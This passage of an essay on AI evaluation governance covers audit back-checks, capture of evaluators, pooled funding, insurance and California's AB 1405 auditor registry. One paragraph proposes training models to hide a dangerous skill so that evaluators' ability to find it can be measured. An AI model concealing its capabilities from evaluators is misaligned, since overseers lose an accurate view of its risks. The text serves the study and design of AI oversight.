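More honest reports may also do less good in AI than in pollution control, where the worst polluters cleaned up when they faced severe penalties. If METR reports a serious problem, no regulator automatically threatens to shut the developer down.

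#### Back-checks for AI evaluators

Back-checks could also work well for routine AI evaluations. A Gujarat audit team could cover at most 15 plants a year, with three visits to each, so a 20% check would repeat about nine visits. At around seven readings per visit, that gives about 63 comparisons a year, though readings from the same visit aren't independent. A funder of AI evaluations could get a similar number of comparisons by asking a second team to regrade a random sample of an evaluator's transcripts. If the second team also reran a fifth of the tests, at $40,000 each, the reruns would add $8,000 to the average cost of a test. The developer would have to keep an unchanged copy of the model and let the second team use it.

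Regrading transcripts would catch carelessness and some dishonesty, but not poor elicitation, because an evaluator who never found the right prompt can still report her failed attempts accurately.

A funder could measure elicitation by giving evaluators models with known flaws. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A funder could similarly train some models to hide a dangerous skill, mix them with ordinary models and count how many each evaluator finds. If one evaluator finds 90% of such flaws and another 60%, the funder would have an even chance of telling them apart with about 14 flawed models, and an 80% chance with 29. The funder would not have to wait years for the results. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and an evaluator could score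 well by learning to recognise them.

### A simulation of evaluator capture

An evaluator is captured when it serves the interests of the developers it depends on for revenue. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, using a market with six developers, one evaluator, a regulator, investors, the press and 51 groups of customers. Each month, the developers decide how much to spend on research, safety and product development. The evaluator scores the developers' models, and the scores influence which developers attract customers and money.

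In the captured version, the evaluator becomes a company that charges developers for each model they submit. A developer can submit up to ten models a month, and only the best score counts. Developers who pay also get inside information about how new benchmarks weight different skills, and some have extra money from a parent company to spend on submissions.

Dave and colleagues ran the simulation both with simple rules making the decisions and with language models making many of them.

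| Effect of capture | Simple rules (30 runs) | Language models (2 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Market concentration, on a scale from 0 to 1 | +0.041 | −0.029 |
| Gap between scores and customer satisfaction | not reported | +0.010 |
| Average share of budgets spent on safety | not reported | −1.1 percentage points |

The wider gap between scores and satisfaction follows largely from the simulation's assumptions. If a model's true score is 70 and its measured score varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten attempts will average about 73. The simulation calculates customer satisfaction from the model's true abilities, which don't improve when the developer buys another attempt, and the fees come out of the developer's research budget. Dave and colleagues also made the inside information valuable enough for its effect to stand out from random variation, and they removed the usual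 delay in reporting scores, which made inflation as easy as possible.

Market concentration, which the assumptions don't directly determine, rose in the version with simple rules and fell in the version with language models. The rise could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.20), and two language model runs are too few to establish a decrease. In those runs, one developer, Apex, gained about 8 percentage points of market share while spending a smaller share of its budget on safety. Dave and colleagues attribute this to the extra submissions and inside information, and they present all these results as hypotheses to test.

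The simulation provides little evidence about whether developers should pay evaluators, because its evaluator never falsifies a score to please a customer. It also leaves out competition between evaluators and the risk of losing reputation, two of the main forces that might limit capture. It does show how an evaluator could measure every submission honestly and still mislead people by publishing only the best score. There is a real precedent for this, as Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, before it released Llama 4. A simple remedy is to publish the number of submissions and the average score along with the best score.

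### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would then choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they cite, $19 billion to $100 billion, each company would pay about $10 million to $50 million, which they say is similar to what large American companies pay their auditors.

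An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for evaluators and move them to a different developer after a fixed period. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and developers that retaliated would face sanctions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first members together and provide the initial funding.

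The amounts are realistic. If four companies each paid $50 million, they would raise $200 million, about what Anthropic alone expects to invest in an average year of its partnership with Accenture. A developer that supplied a quarter of the fund's money would also have less power over an evaluator than if it were the evaluator's only client.

But the developers would still share an interest in lenient evaluations. If contributions were voluntary, they could threaten to leave together, and the fund's managers would find this hard to ignore if its first money came from the developers' industry body. A compulsory levy would be much safer. The fund would also need a guarantee of access for its evaluators, because choosing an evaluator achieves little if the developer can turn her away.

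Requiring a proven track record could also lead the fund to favour the evaluators who have been around longest, because it takes many settled claims to prove accuracy. The fund could instead give newcomers small jobs and back-check more of their work.

A single fund would also have great power over evaluators, because an evaluator that displeased it might have no other source of income. This is a good reason for donors and governments to keep paying for some evaluations themselves.

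### Payment by regulators or insurers

A regulator could collect the levy and choose the evaluators. Unlike a voluntary fund, it could have the legal power to demand access and act on the results. In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors, so it doesn't show that a regulator would do these jobs well. The court had introduced outside audits because people thought the regulator's own inspections had failed.

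Insurers have a more direct reason to want the truth. Suppose an insurer covers the $10 million loss in the novice example and trusts the evaluator who hides half of his positive results. After a negative report, the insurer would think the probability of a claim was 3% when it was 13%, and would charge about $1 million too little. An insurer that understood this would pay for honest evaluations, and it could pass on some of the benefit by charging safer developers less.

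Steam boiler inspection is a precedent. After a fatal explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the inspection organisations known as TÜV.

The approach is weaker for catastrophes. If a disaster would cause $2 billion of damage but the policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $1.99 billion. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks are harder to insure than local accidents because they could affect many people at once. They want laws that make developers liable for the harm their systems cause, since a developer that won't have to pay for damage doesn't need insurance against it.

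### Accreditation and California's registry

Accreditation means a recognised body checks evaluators against a standard before they can do certain work. At a workshop reported by Freedom to Tinker, the researcher Deb Raji complained that AI auditing has little standardisation and that auditors lack protection from retaliation. A California law, AB 1405, addresses parts of both problems. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, along with a law on how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law.

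*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a developer needs to comply with state law. A voluntary study of what a model can do would probably not count as such an audit.

Registered auditors must follow several rules on independence:

- They can't audit a developer if they have a financial, business or other relationship with it that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.
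- They can't evaluate their own work.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the developer while taking part in its audit.
- People who had significant responsibility for the subject of an audit at the developer can't work on the audit for 12 months after leaving.

The law explicitly allows reasonable payment for the audit itself, so developers can still choose and pay their auditors. A firm in Accenture's position could have difficulty meeting the first rule because of its other business with Anthropic. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for a year after an audit. The final law lets them start negotiating for one as soon as their part in the audit ends, so an auditor who hopes for such a job still has a reason to be lenient.

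The law does more for transparency. Auditors must tell the developer what they didn't assess and where they lacked access or evidence, and keep the records behind their results for ten years. Those records would make later back-checks possible. The law also bans retaliation against an auditor's employees who report violations, but it doesn't protect the auditor from a developer that refuses to hire it again.

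A buyer could learn from the registry how an auditor says it works, but registration isn't a measure of quality, and the state must publish a statement that it doesn't endorse the auditors. Auditors have to describe their methods and the basis for any accuracy claims, but they don't have to pass a test of skill or publish a track record. The state will collect complaints of misconduct and can remove auditors who break the rules, but the law doesn't require it to publish the complaints.

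Some of the software industry opposed the idea. The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) asked legislators to reject an earlier version.

### Why developers want to choose

Developers have some good reasons to want a say in who evaluates them. An outsider with deep access could leak trade secrets or the model itself, so Anthropic keeps its models' architecture from evaluators.

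Changing evaluators is also expensive, because a new team has to learn how the developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields where this cost is high. A developer that can't choose its evaluator could also be overcharged, since it can't switch to another. The Gujarat experiment prevented this by fixing the fee in advance.

These are arguments for security rules, longer assignments and fixed fees, but not for letting a developer pick the evaluator it likes best. The developer can still hire anyone to answer its own questions, as long as it doesn't present the result as an independent evaluation.

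A compromise is to let the developer reject a few evaluators on security grounds and have the fund choose at random from the rest. Suppose six evaluators are qualified and one of them is lenient. A developer that chose freely could hire the lenient one every time. With a random draw, it would get that evaluator 17% of the time, and still only 25% of the time if it could first reject two of the others. The fund could also require the developer to publish its reasons for each rejection, to discourage it from rejecting evaluators merely for being strict.
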